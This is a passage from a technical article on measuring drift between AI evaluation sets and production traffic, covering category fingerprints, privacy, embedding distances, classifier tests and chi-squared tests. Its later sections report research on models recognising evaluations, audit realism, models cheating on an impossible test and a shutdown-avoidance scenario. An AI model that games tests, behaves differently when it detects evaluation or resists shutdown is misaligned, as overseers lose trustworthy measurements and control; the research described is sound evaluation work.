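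A complete table of all combinations would avoid this, but it would be far too large. The 14 dimensions that take a single value already allow about 20 billion combinations, most of which never occur. A *Chow–Liu tree*, a method from 1968, keeps only the strongest links between pairs:

1. Calculate the mutual information for each of the 210 pairs of dimensions.
2. Link the pair with the highest value, then the next highest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. After 20 links, all 21 dimensions form one tree.
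3. Choose the dimension with the most links as the root, and draw its label from its production shares.
4. Move outwards along the links, drawing each label from its shares among requests that have the label just drawn for its neighbour.

If file format is a child of output type in the tree, a row sampled with the output type "presentation" will usually get PowerPoint as its file format. Of all models built from a tree of pairwise dependencies, this one is closest to the full distribution. But it treats two branches as independent once their parent's label is known, so it can miss patterns that involve three dimensions at once.

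ProxyDrift corrects for two problems caused by small samples. First, unrelated dimensions appear to share information by chance. The spurious amount is about (a − 1)(b − 1)/2N for N requests and dimensions with a and b values. For intent (25 values) and subject (21 values), 1,000 requests would produce a spurious 0.24, enough to create a false link. ProxyDrift multiplies the estimate by a factor that simplifies to N/(N + 5ab), which is 0.28 here and approaches 1 as N grows. Second, a rare label may have only a handful of requests from which to estimate the shares of its neighbour. ProxyDrift tests whether those shares differ from the overall ones and mixes the two, weighting the overall shares by the square root of the p-value. At p = 0.04, the mixture is 20% overall shares and 80% shares for that label.

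### Finding bad categories with round trips

A category is useful only if the classifier can apply it consistently. To check this, Levit and colleagues took 450 rows of labels, had a model write three requests from each row, and ran the classifier on the new requests. They then measured the distance between the original labels and the new ones, where 0 means no change. Confusing "brief" with "moderate" adds less distance than confusing it with "extensive".

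The mean distance was 0.282 at first. The three requests written from one row tended to have similar distances, while the averages for different rows varied more, so much of the error came from particular labels and not from randomness in the models. Levit and colleagues used tables of which labels turned into which to find the problems. They dropped some dimensions, including one for the user's expertise, merged values that the model couldn't tell apart, split ones that were too broad, and rewrote definitions. The mean distance fell to 0.158, and the number of rows that failed to complete the trip fell from 31 to 2. Some confusion remained; for example, rare emotions such as curiosity often came back as "neutral".

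The improvement is real but probably somewhat overstated, because Levit and colleagues used the same 450 rows to find the faults and to measure the repair. Merging categories also shortens the distance automatically, and a scheme with one value per dimension would score a perfect 0 while detecting no drift. More importantly, a round trip measures whether two models agree. If both use "consultative" in the same wrong sense, the label comes back unchanged but is still wrong for real requests.

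### How well the synthetic sets matched production

Before revising the categories, Levit and colleagues tested the generator on requests to create Excel files, using traffic from 2 to 8 April 2026 as the reference. They compared an older evaluation set, written by hand to cover the product's functions, with two synthetic sets of about 1,000 rows each.

| Evaluation set | Alignment score |
|---|---|
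| Hand-made | 0.284 |
| Synthetic, labels drawn independently | 0.897 |
| Synthetic, labels drawn with the Chow–Liu tree | 0.917 |

Both samplers drew from the same production shares that the score uses as its standard, so their high scores show that they work as intended, but not that the finished requests resemble what users write or would match the following week's traffic. Levit and colleagues acknowledge this for the independent sampler, and they attribute the tree's slightly higher score to the links it preserves between dimensions. That explanation is doubtful, since the score compares dimensions one at a time and doesn't measure those links. With only one set from each sampler, the gap of 0.02 could be chance.

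The hand-made set's 0.284 is more informative because nobody fitted that set to the production shares. But the score may be low partly because a set written to cover every function is likely to have fairly even shares, and the reshuffling correction lowers the score of such sets.

The Excel agent also scored lower on the production-aligned synthetic set than on the hand-made one. A language model rated its work on a scale of 1 to 5. Accuracy fell from 4.29 on the hand-made set to 3.71 on the synthetic one, reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44, and the average drop over five criteria was about 0.3. Levit and colleagues conclude that conventional test sets inflate scores. This is plausible, but the sets differ in who wrote the requests as well as in the mix of requests. A synthetic request might be harder, for example, because it refers to a file that doesn't exist. Reweighting the hand-made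 items to match the production mix would help to separate the two causes.

Levit and colleagues also asked a language model to tell 100 synthetic requests from 100 human ones. Its accuracy was 54%, which is consistent with guessing, but this was mainly because it labelled nearly every request human. After they described typical signs of synthetic text to it, its accuracy rose to 65%. It identified human requests by their typos, mixed languages and unstated context, which suggests that the synthetic requests are tidier than real traffic.

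### Using the labels to find failures

If some requests come with user feedback, category counts can also show how ratings vary by category. Among 5,293 rated requests to generate documents, seven dimensions helped predict whether users gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. One was formality, which Levit and colleagues had used as their example of a dimension where drift matters less. Whole dimensions improved the predictions only slightly, but some single labels improved them a lot. For example, requests that expressed frustration got a thumbs-down 93% of the time.

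In a second study of questions about Excel files, Levit and colleagues labelled whether each question depended on formulas, filters or sorting, charts, or cell styling. All four groups had more complaints than average, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. The labels only suggested where to look, and the engineers had to inspect the system to discover that the software was dropping formulas and filter settings from the spreadsheets before the model saw them. After a fix, 8 of 20 sampled questions that had drawn complaints received satisfactory answers.

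### Classifier errors on both sides

Classifier errors usually make drift look smaller, even though the same classifier labels both the evaluation set and the production traffic. Suppose it recognises 80% of spreadsheet requests and wrongly gives the spreadsheet label to 10% of the others. If spreadsheet requests make up 20% of the evaluation set and 30% of production traffic, the measured shares are 24% and 31%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

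Classifier errors can also create false drift. If a new version of the classifier recognises 95% of spreadsheet requests, the production figure rises from 31% to 35.5% even if users' requests haven't changed. Relabelling the old traffic would fix this, but it requires the original text, which a system that keeps only labels doesn't have. The engineer can instead run both versions on the same traffic for a few weeks and measure the difference. Error rates may also differ between production and evaluation data if the evaluation requests are cleaner than real ones.

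The classifier's accuracy on real requests is therefore worth measuring directly. Microsoft has several thousand requests that came with user feedback and that staff are allowed to read. People could label a few hundred of them, and an engineer could use the resulting error rates to correct the category shares, as in Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift.

### Categories discovered from the data

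Microsoft's engineers wrote their categories in advance, so a new kind of request ends up under "other" or in the nearest existing category. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that instead derives its categories from the conversations. Anthropic uses it to study conversations with Claude. A model summarises the task in each conversation in a sentence, without private details. The system embeds the summaries and groups nearby embeddings into clusters. A model then names the clusters and arranges them into a hierarchy, from broad areas such as writing down to thousands of specific tasks.

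To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On real traffic, it revealed a network of automated accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on one topic. ProxyDrift would probably have counted those requests as ordinary content generation.

Categories discovered by clustering are less suitable for measuring change than a fixed list. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so an engineer who clustered June and July separately would see drift even if the traffic were identical. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends fixed classifiers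 for measuring how common something is, and clusters for seeing what each category contains. A drift monitor can combine the two by clustering every few months to find categories missing from the fixed list, then applying the revised list to both the evaluation set and production traffic.

Both approaches rely on a model's answers to questions that somebody wrote. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which outside researchers used Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which has less casual and creative use. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. One precaution is to allow "unknown" or "not applicable" as an answer,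 as ProxyDrift does, because a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when there is none.

### What small counts reveal

A table of counts can expose a person even though it contains no text from their requests. Suppose that on a quiet day the office assistant receives only one request in Hindi. The tables that pair language with subject, urgency and emotion show that this request was about law, critical and frustrated. The 20 tables that involve language reveal every label of the request. A colleague who knows who writes in Hindi learns that this person had an urgent legal problem.

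The usual remedy is to hide small counts, and Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A reader can still sometimes recover a hidden count by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 have low frustration and 29% have medium, so exactly one must have high frustration. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy violation unless it leads to an identifiable person or group.

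Many harmless-looking tables together can do the same on a large scale. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) used 34 sets of published counts of age, sex, race and ethnicity to rebuild individual census records. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) shows that some individual records can be recovered with certainty even when many different sets of households fit the published figures.

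ProxyDrift also stores the individual rows of labels outside the compliance boundary, as well as the totals. The labels can combine in billions of ways, so many rows may be unique, and someone who knew a few of a request's labels could look for the matching row and learn the rest. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, tested 14 broadly similar attacks on 13 ways of protecting tables of personal data. Two methods that release real records with some cells hidden or swapped were the most exposed. The tests didn't use chat logs, but the result is a reason to delete the rows once the daily totals exist.

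Clio has no formal privacy guarantee either, and relies on models to summarise, filter and check the data in several layers. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that details of a particular user's conversation can still leak through such layers, using a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats.

### What differential privacy adds

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect what is published. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set E of possible outputs,

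Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one request can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7. This limit holds whatever else the reader knows, so subtraction and outside information no longer defeat the protection.

The usual way to protect category counts is to add random noise to each one. If each request appears in one count and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 requests, which is small compared with the sampling variation of 6.5 in the count of spreadsheet requests among 200. But the noise grows with the number of tables. Each request appears in at least 21 tables of shares, so protecting them all under a total ε of 1 with this kind of noise raises the standard deviation to about 30. Adding the 210 pair tables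 raises it to about 330. That much noise would hardly change a count of 100,000 requests a day, but it would make a count of 100 unusable. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that noise has a bigger effect on small groups.

Publishing fewer tables reduces the noise. In *Winning the NIST Contest*, McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021) generate synthetic records much as ProxyDrift does, but they choose a limited number of small tables and add noise to the counts before using them. ProxyDrift's tree has only 20 links, so it could also work from a small selection of tables, although choosing the links from private data also uses some of the privacy budget.

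Google has built a system much like ProxyDrift that includes this protection. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, a phone app that transcribes speech. A model sorts transcripts by topic inside sealed hardware that Google's staff can't look into, and the system releases only a noisy table of topic counts, with ε = 1. The model's instructions can change freely because the privacy guarantee depends on the counting step, not on the model leaving out private details.

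The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as protecting a user, but *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) defines the protected unit as a single upload from a device. The two are the same only if each user uploads once. If a person sends the office assistant 40 requests a day, protecting each request is much weaker than protecting the person. Covering all 40 would require either 40 times the noise or a cap on how many requests from one account enter the table.

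Fixed categories have a privacy advantage. If the list is built from the data, a category's presence proves that somebody sent such a request, even when its count is noisy. The standard solution, explained on the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, is to publish a category only when its noisy count exceeds a threshold. Like a minimum group size, the threshold hides rare and new categories. Liu and colleagues measured a similar loss when they built a differentially private version of Clio's method. It covered 72% of the ordinary version's topics with weak privacy settings and 8% with strong ones, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

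Privacy noise also affects the drift measurement because it makes two fingerprints of the same traffic differ, mostly in their rare categories. The Jensen–Shannon distance is especially sensitive to categories that seem to be present in only one fingerprint. An engineer who compares protected counts therefore has to include this noise when working out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

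## Comparing texts by embeddings, classifiers and language-model judges

Category counts can reveal changes only in the features someone chose to list. Other methods need no list because they compare the requests directly. An engineer can turn each request into an embedding and measure how far the evaluation set's embeddings lie from those of the production sample, or test how well a classifier or a language model can tell the two sets apart. The results still depend on other choices, such as the embedding model, the number of clusters or the judge.

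### The distance between average embeddings

The simplest comparison measures the distance between the average embedding of the production traffic and that of the evaluation data. This works when most requests shift in the same direction, for example when a product's users switch from English to Japanese, but fails when shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose an embedding has only one number, which runs from 1 for trivial requests to 5 for very hard ones. Every item in the evaluation set is at 3. In production, half the requests are at 1 and half are at 5. Both averages are 3, so the distance between them is 0, although no production request resembles any evaluation item. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which makes identical averages unlikely, but a change in the spread of requests can still barely move the average.

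### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, avoids this problem by comparing records in pairs. It uses a *kernel*, a function k that scores the similarity of two records. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings. It gives 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* σ controls how fast it falls. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula, in which x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution and y and y′ from the other:

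MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

If the distributions are the same, records are as similar between the two sets as within each set, and MMD² is 0. In the example with σ = 2, the average similarity is 1 within the evaluation set, 0.568 within production and 0.607 between them. MMD² is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.607 + 0.568, or about 0.35, whereas the distance between averages was 0.

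The distance between averages is a special case of MMD. If the kernel is the dot product of two embeddings, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the averages. A Gaussian kernel has the same effect as adding many more features to each embedding before averaging. Gretton and colleagues proved that these features are enough to make the MMD of two distributions 0 only if the distributions are identical.

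That guarantee applies to complete distributions, but with a finite sample, a badly chosen bandwidth can hide a real difference. At σ = 20, all the requests in the example look nearly alike, and MMD² falls from 0.35 to 0.00007. The usual choice, according to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), is the median of all pairwise distances, which is 2 here. MMD is also slow on large samples, since 10,000 records on each side make about 200 million pairs. A faster version uses fewer pairs but needs more data to detect the same change.

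An engineer can't tell from an MMD of 0.35 what has changed, but the *witness function* that Gretton and colleagues describe can help. Its value at any point is the point's average similarity to the records in one set minus its average similarity to those in the other. They illustrate it with two bell-shaped distributions that have the same mean and variance, one with a sharper peak and heavier tails. The function is negative at the peak and in the tails and positive in between. An engineer could sort requests by this value and read those at both ends of the list.

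### Histograms over embedding clusters

Another method turns embeddings back into counts. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe the version that Fiddler AI, a company that sells monitoring software, had run for 18 months:

1. Divide the baseline embeddings into k clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that looks for k centre points and puts each record with its nearest centre.
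2. Record each cluster's share of the baseline.
3. Assign every production record to the nearest of the same centres, and record the new shares.
4. Compare the two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that ProxyDrift uses.

Keeping the cluster centres fixed avoids the false drift that comes from clustering each month separately. But, as with a fixed category list, new kinds of request get no group of their own, so a surge in requests for legal advice might look like a small rise in document drafting.

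Using more clusters reveals finer changes but leaves fewer records in each cluster. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the gains levelled off at between 6 and 10 clusters. That number may be too low for production traffic, because two of their three datasets had only five and eight labelled groups. They created drift in those datasets by changing the mix of groups, which should be fairly easy to detect with an embedding of topic or vocabulary.

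The choice of embedding still mattered. Of the six compared, Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, was consistently poor. BERT (an early language model) and a method based on word frequencies did well on some data and badly on other data. Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models all did well, though none was always the best.

### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure for comparing machine-written text with human text. It also starts with clusters, but it clusters both samples together, so a type of request that appears in only one sample can form its own cluster. The drawback is that the clusters change with every comparison.

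Let P be the evaluation set's cluster shares and Q those of production. MAUVE compares each with a mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ runs from 0 to 1. The gap is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(P|R) = Σ P ln(P/R), the same kind of sum as in the Jensen–Shannon calculation. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve:

(exp(−c × KL(Q|R)), exp(−c × KL(P|R)))

The first coordinate falls if production contains requests that are rare in the evaluation set, and the second falls if the evaluation set contains requests that are rare in production. MAUVE is the area under the curve, which is 1 when the shares are identical. Pillutla and colleagues recommend a scaling constant of c = 5 and use 500 clusters by default.

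With c = 5, two samples that have no cluster in common score about 0.004. Small differences barely lower the score. If we treat the office assistant's three request types as clusters, its evaluation set scores 0.996 against production, although the difference in the mix of requests changes the success rate by three points. If Seegmiller and Preum used the same constant, their 0.05 for prompts from different regions would be near the bottom of the scale.

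The MAUVE score also depends on the sample size and the number of clusters. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, varied only these two, keeping the model and dataset fixed. With the standard choice of one cluster for every ten texts, the score still hadn't settled at 5,000 texts. Pillutla and colleagues had found MAUVE robust because it ranked text generators in almost the same order with anywhere from 100 to 5,000 clusters. Both findings can be true, since the ranking can stay the same while all the scores change. But a drift monitor usually relies on the score itself, so a rule such as "investigate below 0.9" applies only to the sample size and number of clusters it was set for. Scoring two random halves of the production sample against each other shows what score to expect without drift, provided that the comparison with evaluation data uses samples the same size as those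 halves.

### How the embedding changes the answer

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, took two sets of 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, each about 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in every paragraph of one set, then calculated MAUVE using embeddings from two language models.

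| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

When MAUVE uses GPT-2 embeddings, adding ten nonsense tokens to the start of every text hardly changes the score, but adding them to the end lowers it almost to the minimum. MAUVE takes its embedding from the model's last position, and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text. The developer's instructions usually come at the start of a production request, so a change to them could fail to show up in a GPT-2 embedding.

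He et al. recommend models like RoBERTa. That is reasonable for detecting errors in generated text, but RoBERTa's sensitivity may be a drawback for detecting drift. A new ten-token header on every request could make two otherwise identical months of traffic look completely different.

These results seem to conflict with the rank correlation of 0.993 that Pillutla and colleagues found between MAUVE scores from GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but they could both be right. Pillutla and colleagues compared whole text generators, whose faults probably appear throughout a text. Scores that agree on such differences won't necessarily agree on a change in one place.

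Averaging token vectors over a whole text gives the start as much weight as the end, but Kornhardt and colleagues report that MAUVE scores based on such averages are already close to zero when 10% of the tokens are meaningless markers, so they can't distinguish moderate corruption from severe. Two texts can also have the same average even if their token vectors are spread quite differently. The researchers' alternative, SOL, keeps a separate vector for every token and compares the resulting clouds of points. They tested it on generated text, not on user requests.

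*ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five common embedding models that by default cut off text after 75 to 256 tokens. If a user pastes in a ten-page contract and puts the question at the end, the embedding would cover at most the contract's first page. The same study scored one synthetic dataset with several embedding models and found that weaker models can give a higher MAUVE score. A good score may therefore mean that the evaluation set matches production, or that the embedding model doesn't capture the difference.

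### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

A *classifier two-sample test* compares two sets of records without requiring a choice of distance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. Equal numbers of evaluation and production records are labeled by source and shuffled, and some are set aside. A classifier is trained on the rest to predict the source, and its accuracy is measured on the records set aside. If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy should be near 50%.

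Each guess is then like a coin toss, which has a variance of 1/4. Accuracy is the average of n such tosses, so its variance is 1/(4n) and its standard deviation is 1/(2√n). With 400 held-out records, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, and accuracy would exceed about 54% by chance only 5% of the time.

The accuracy is also easy to interpret, because the best possible classifier's accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation distance. It achieves this by picking the side on which a given kind of request is more common. In the office assistant example, the distance is 0.10, so a classifier that sees only the request type can be at most 55% accurate. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with that accuracy would have a 64% chance of passing the 5% threshold with 400 held-out records, and a 94% chance with 1,000. The chi-squared test has about the same power with 400 records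 in total and needs no extra records for training, but it requires knowing beforehand which feature to count, which the classifier does not.

As with other tests, the formula assumes independent records. If one customer's requests appear in both the training and the held-out records, the classifier can learn to recognise that customer, and its accuracy will exceed 50% even when the two samples come from the same population of customers. Keeping all of a customer's records on one side of the split prevents this. The standard deviation should then use the effective sample size.

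### Finding out what the classifier has learned

A classifier that succeeds can also show how the texts differ. The engineer can read the records that it classified most confidently, or check which features have the most weight. In a test on papers from a machine-learning conference, the features that marked papers on Bayesian inference included the word stems "infer", "markov" and "carlo", while "inequ", "norm" and "hilbert" marked papers on learning theory.

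Husain (2024), in *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, recommends the method for routine checks on AI products, starting with a simple classifier that uses individual tokens as features. In one real case, where a model was behaving unexpectedly, the classifier distinguished two of the project's datasets. The most important tokens included "UI-FORMAT" and "END-UI-FORMAT", which helped reveal an accidental change in a prompt template.

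Husain treats an AUC of 0.60 or more as drift. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random record from one set above a random record from the other, so 0.5 is chance. This threshold ignores sample size. With 20 held-out records on each side, the AUC would exceed 0.60 by chance about one time in seven even if there were no drift. Husain also warns that the classifier may fail to detect drift only because it or its features are inadequate.

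In the template case, formatting was the real cause of the fault. Often, though, formatting hides the differences an engineer wants to measure. A similar problem arose when Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained classifiers to distinguish photographs from computer-generated images. Accuracy was nearly perfect whether the images looked good or bad, because the generators had left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels. To compare what the images looked like, they had to replace the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs.

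*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows the same problem with text. It studies *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, using what is essentially a classifier two-sample test. Devbunova trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to separate benchmark questions from real user prompts. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the user prompts, so Devbunova matched the lengths first. A language model then rewrote some of the user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

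| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

*Share of each group that the classifier labelled as evaluation*

The first classifier had learned to recognise the format of a benchmark. It labelled nearly all the user prompts rewritten in that format as evaluation, and none of the conversational test prompts. Rewriting user prompts in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the classifier was responding to layout rather than style. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controls for such surface features for the same reason.

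The second classifier did much better, but this is weaker evidence that it had learned what an evaluation is, because it could have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts instead. The conversational test prompts all came from one dataset, MuTual, and the rewritten prompts all came from one language model.

For a drift check, running the test on both the original records and versions in a common format is more informative than only testing with the formatting removed. If accuracy falls from 95% on the originals to 52% on the reformatted versions, most of the difference was layout. Layout might still matter, since a system can perform differently on a neat multiple-choice question and on the same question in a rambling message.

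### Language-model judges and the realism win rate

A classifier needs many records to learn from, which is a problem for agent transcripts that run to hundreds of steps. A language model can judge these transcripts without further training. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the software environment while it tests another model. Without real materials, the auditor has to invent the developer instructions, the tools and the code.

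Their measure, the *realism win rate*, is the share of pairs in which a judge, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the audit transcript as more realistic than the real one. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

The main experiment used five programming scenarios, with ten audits of each. The auditor asked the model to fix a bug and told it not to change the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The audits' average win rate rose from 4.6% with invented materials to 32.8% when the auditor could use real developer instructions, tool definitions and codebases, so the judge's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 67.2%. The judge also cited the transcript being "too clean" much less often. It cited contradictory tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

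The real side of the comparison consisted of only 25 transcripts, all from one researcher's own work with Claude Code. Comparing them with 50 audits gives 1,250 pairs, but every audit is compared with the same 25 transcripts, so any peculiarity of that person's work affects the whole result. A second set contained 30 transcripts, a mix of Claude Code sessions and WildChat conversations. When Kissane and colleagues showed a judge one audit among many real conversations, it sometimes picked out the audit because it was much longer than the WildChat chats, which is weak evidence about realism. They preferred pairs partly because a narrow comparison set can mislead a judge in this way. Judges also vary greatly in skill, so win rates from different judges are not comparable.

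The judge also tended to mistake harmful real conversations for tests. When both transcripts in a pair were real, Sonnet 4.5 rated harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic and Claude Code sessions the most. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. An evaluation about a harmful request can therefore get a low win rate even if it is worded exactly as a user would write it. A fairer target than 50% is the win rate of real conversations of the same kind against the same comparison set.

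Real materials sometimes help little because the scenario itself is implausible. One audit told the model that it was about to be shut down and gave it a chance to prevent this. The audit's win rate was near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0% without those materials and 19.3% with them. Realistic examples also did little for chat audits, where the user's message has to be convincing.

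Making the programming tasks more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on them. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more on the more realistic versions, but the uncertainty was large. A low win rate is a reason to doubt an evaluation's result, though it doesn't prove the result is wrong.

### Can a model recognise an evaluation?

Williams and colleagues build realistic tests by simulating a deployment. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and have a model write the next response. To find out whether the results looked like tests, they gave individual transcripts to GPT-5.2, which had also written the responses in them, and asked it to classify each as production traffic or an evaluation. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, which means reasoning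 about how someone will check or score the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as evaluation | Mentions being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0.000% | 1.46% |

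Across all traditional evaluations, including private ones the model was unlikely to have seen, the first figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on production traffic mainly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, which resemble tests.

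With more than 200,000 conversations in each set, the difference between 5.38% and 5.12% is too large to be chance, but it matters little. A small difference is unsurprising because everything before the last response was real. Even equal rates wouldn't prove that the two sets are indistinguishable, because the detector checked each transcript separately for signs of a test and could have missed other differences that a direct comparison would reveal.

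In the SWE-Bench row, the detector identified every transcript as an evaluation when asked, but the model that did the tasks never stated that it was in an alignment test. A monitor that searches only for such statements would greatly underestimate how recognisable an evaluation is.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools return results that depend on files, networks and other systems. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model supplied the tool results. A second model, based on GPT-5.4, saw the shared start of each session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to find the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time at first. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator had four additional resources:

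- the original session, including its tool results
- the codebase as it was at the time
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

A rate of 49.5% is almost exactly chance, so this judge could no longer tell the difference. A different judge might do better, because the researchers had improved the simulator's instructions against this one over several rounds, and had improved the judge between rounds. The original session also helps less when a new model takes a very different path, since there are fewer results to reuse.

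### Matching topics without matching production

An evaluation can match production in topic and still be recognisable as a test. SWE-Bench consists of real problems from software projects, and programming is a common use of AI, but the detector identified every SWE-Bench transcript as a test. Devbunova's rewritten prompts made the same requests as the originals, but changing the layout led to 94.5% of them being classified as evaluations. A category fingerprint could still show a good match with production in both cases. Judges also sometimes mistake harmful but real conversations for tests.

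The two kinds of mismatch need different fixes. If the evaluation set has too few spreadsheet tasks, the company can add more or give them more weight. If its spreadsheet tasks are too tidy, adding more of them will improve the category shares but leave the set just as easy to recognise. An engineer can separate the two problems by pairing each evaluation item with production requests of the same category before running a classifier or a judge. If it can still tell them apart, the cause must be something other than the category mix, such as wording, layout, missing context or an implausible situation.

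## Testing for drift and setting alarm thresholds

Two samples of the same traffic never match exactly, so an engineer can't interpret a distance or a classifier score without knowing how large it gets by chance. A useful alarm threshold also depends on how much drift is worth acting on and how often the test runs.

### One comparison, step by step

1. State the *null hypothesis*, the claim that the test tries to refute. Usually it is that both samples come from the same distribution. Fix the features, the time window and the alarm threshold before looking at the data.
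2. Choose a statistic, a single number that tends to grow as the distributions move apart. The chi-squared statistic suits categories, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic suits quantities such as length, and MMD suits embeddings. A classifier's accuracy also works.
3. Find out how large the statistic gets without drift. A *permutation test* does this by shuffling the records into two random piles many times, as in the first office assistant example. If b of 9,999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/10,000. The extra 1 counts the real arrangement, so the p-value can't be 0.
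4. Report the size of the difference and its margin of error, whether or not the test raises an alarm.

If one account supplies many similar records, the shuffle should move them together. Otherwise the shuffled piles will be more alike than two real samples, and the test will raise too many alarms.

For the office assistant with 200 records on each side, the report for step 4 might show that the share of spreadsheet work is 10 points higher in production, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18 points. Distances need more care because they can't be negative, so sampling noise pushes them up. The total variation distance in the example is 0.10, but two samples of 200 from the same traffic would be about 0.055 apart on average, so it helps to report both figures.

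### The chi-squared and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

With O for each observed count and E for the count expected without drift, the chi-squared statistic is

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

Each of the office assistant's samples has 200 records, with 100 short questions in the evaluation sample and 80 in the production sample. Without drift, we would expect 90 in each, so short questions contribute 2 × 10²/90 = 2.2 to X². Spreadsheet work contributes 2 × 10²/50 = 4.0 and document drafting contributes nothing, so X² is 6.2. Shuffling is unnecessary when the expected counts are large enough, because X² then follows the chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are categories. For three categories, the p-value is e^(−X²/2), which gives 4.5%, the same as shuffling. A common rule is to shuffle if any expected count is below about 5.

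This calculation treats both sides as samples. If the company has labelled its whole evaluation set, it knows the evaluation shares exactly, and only the production side varies by chance. Comparing the 200 production requests with fixed shares of 50%, 30% and 20% gives X² = 14 and a p-value of about 0.1%. The same production data are now much stronger evidence of drift, but the company has to label the rest of the evaluation set once.

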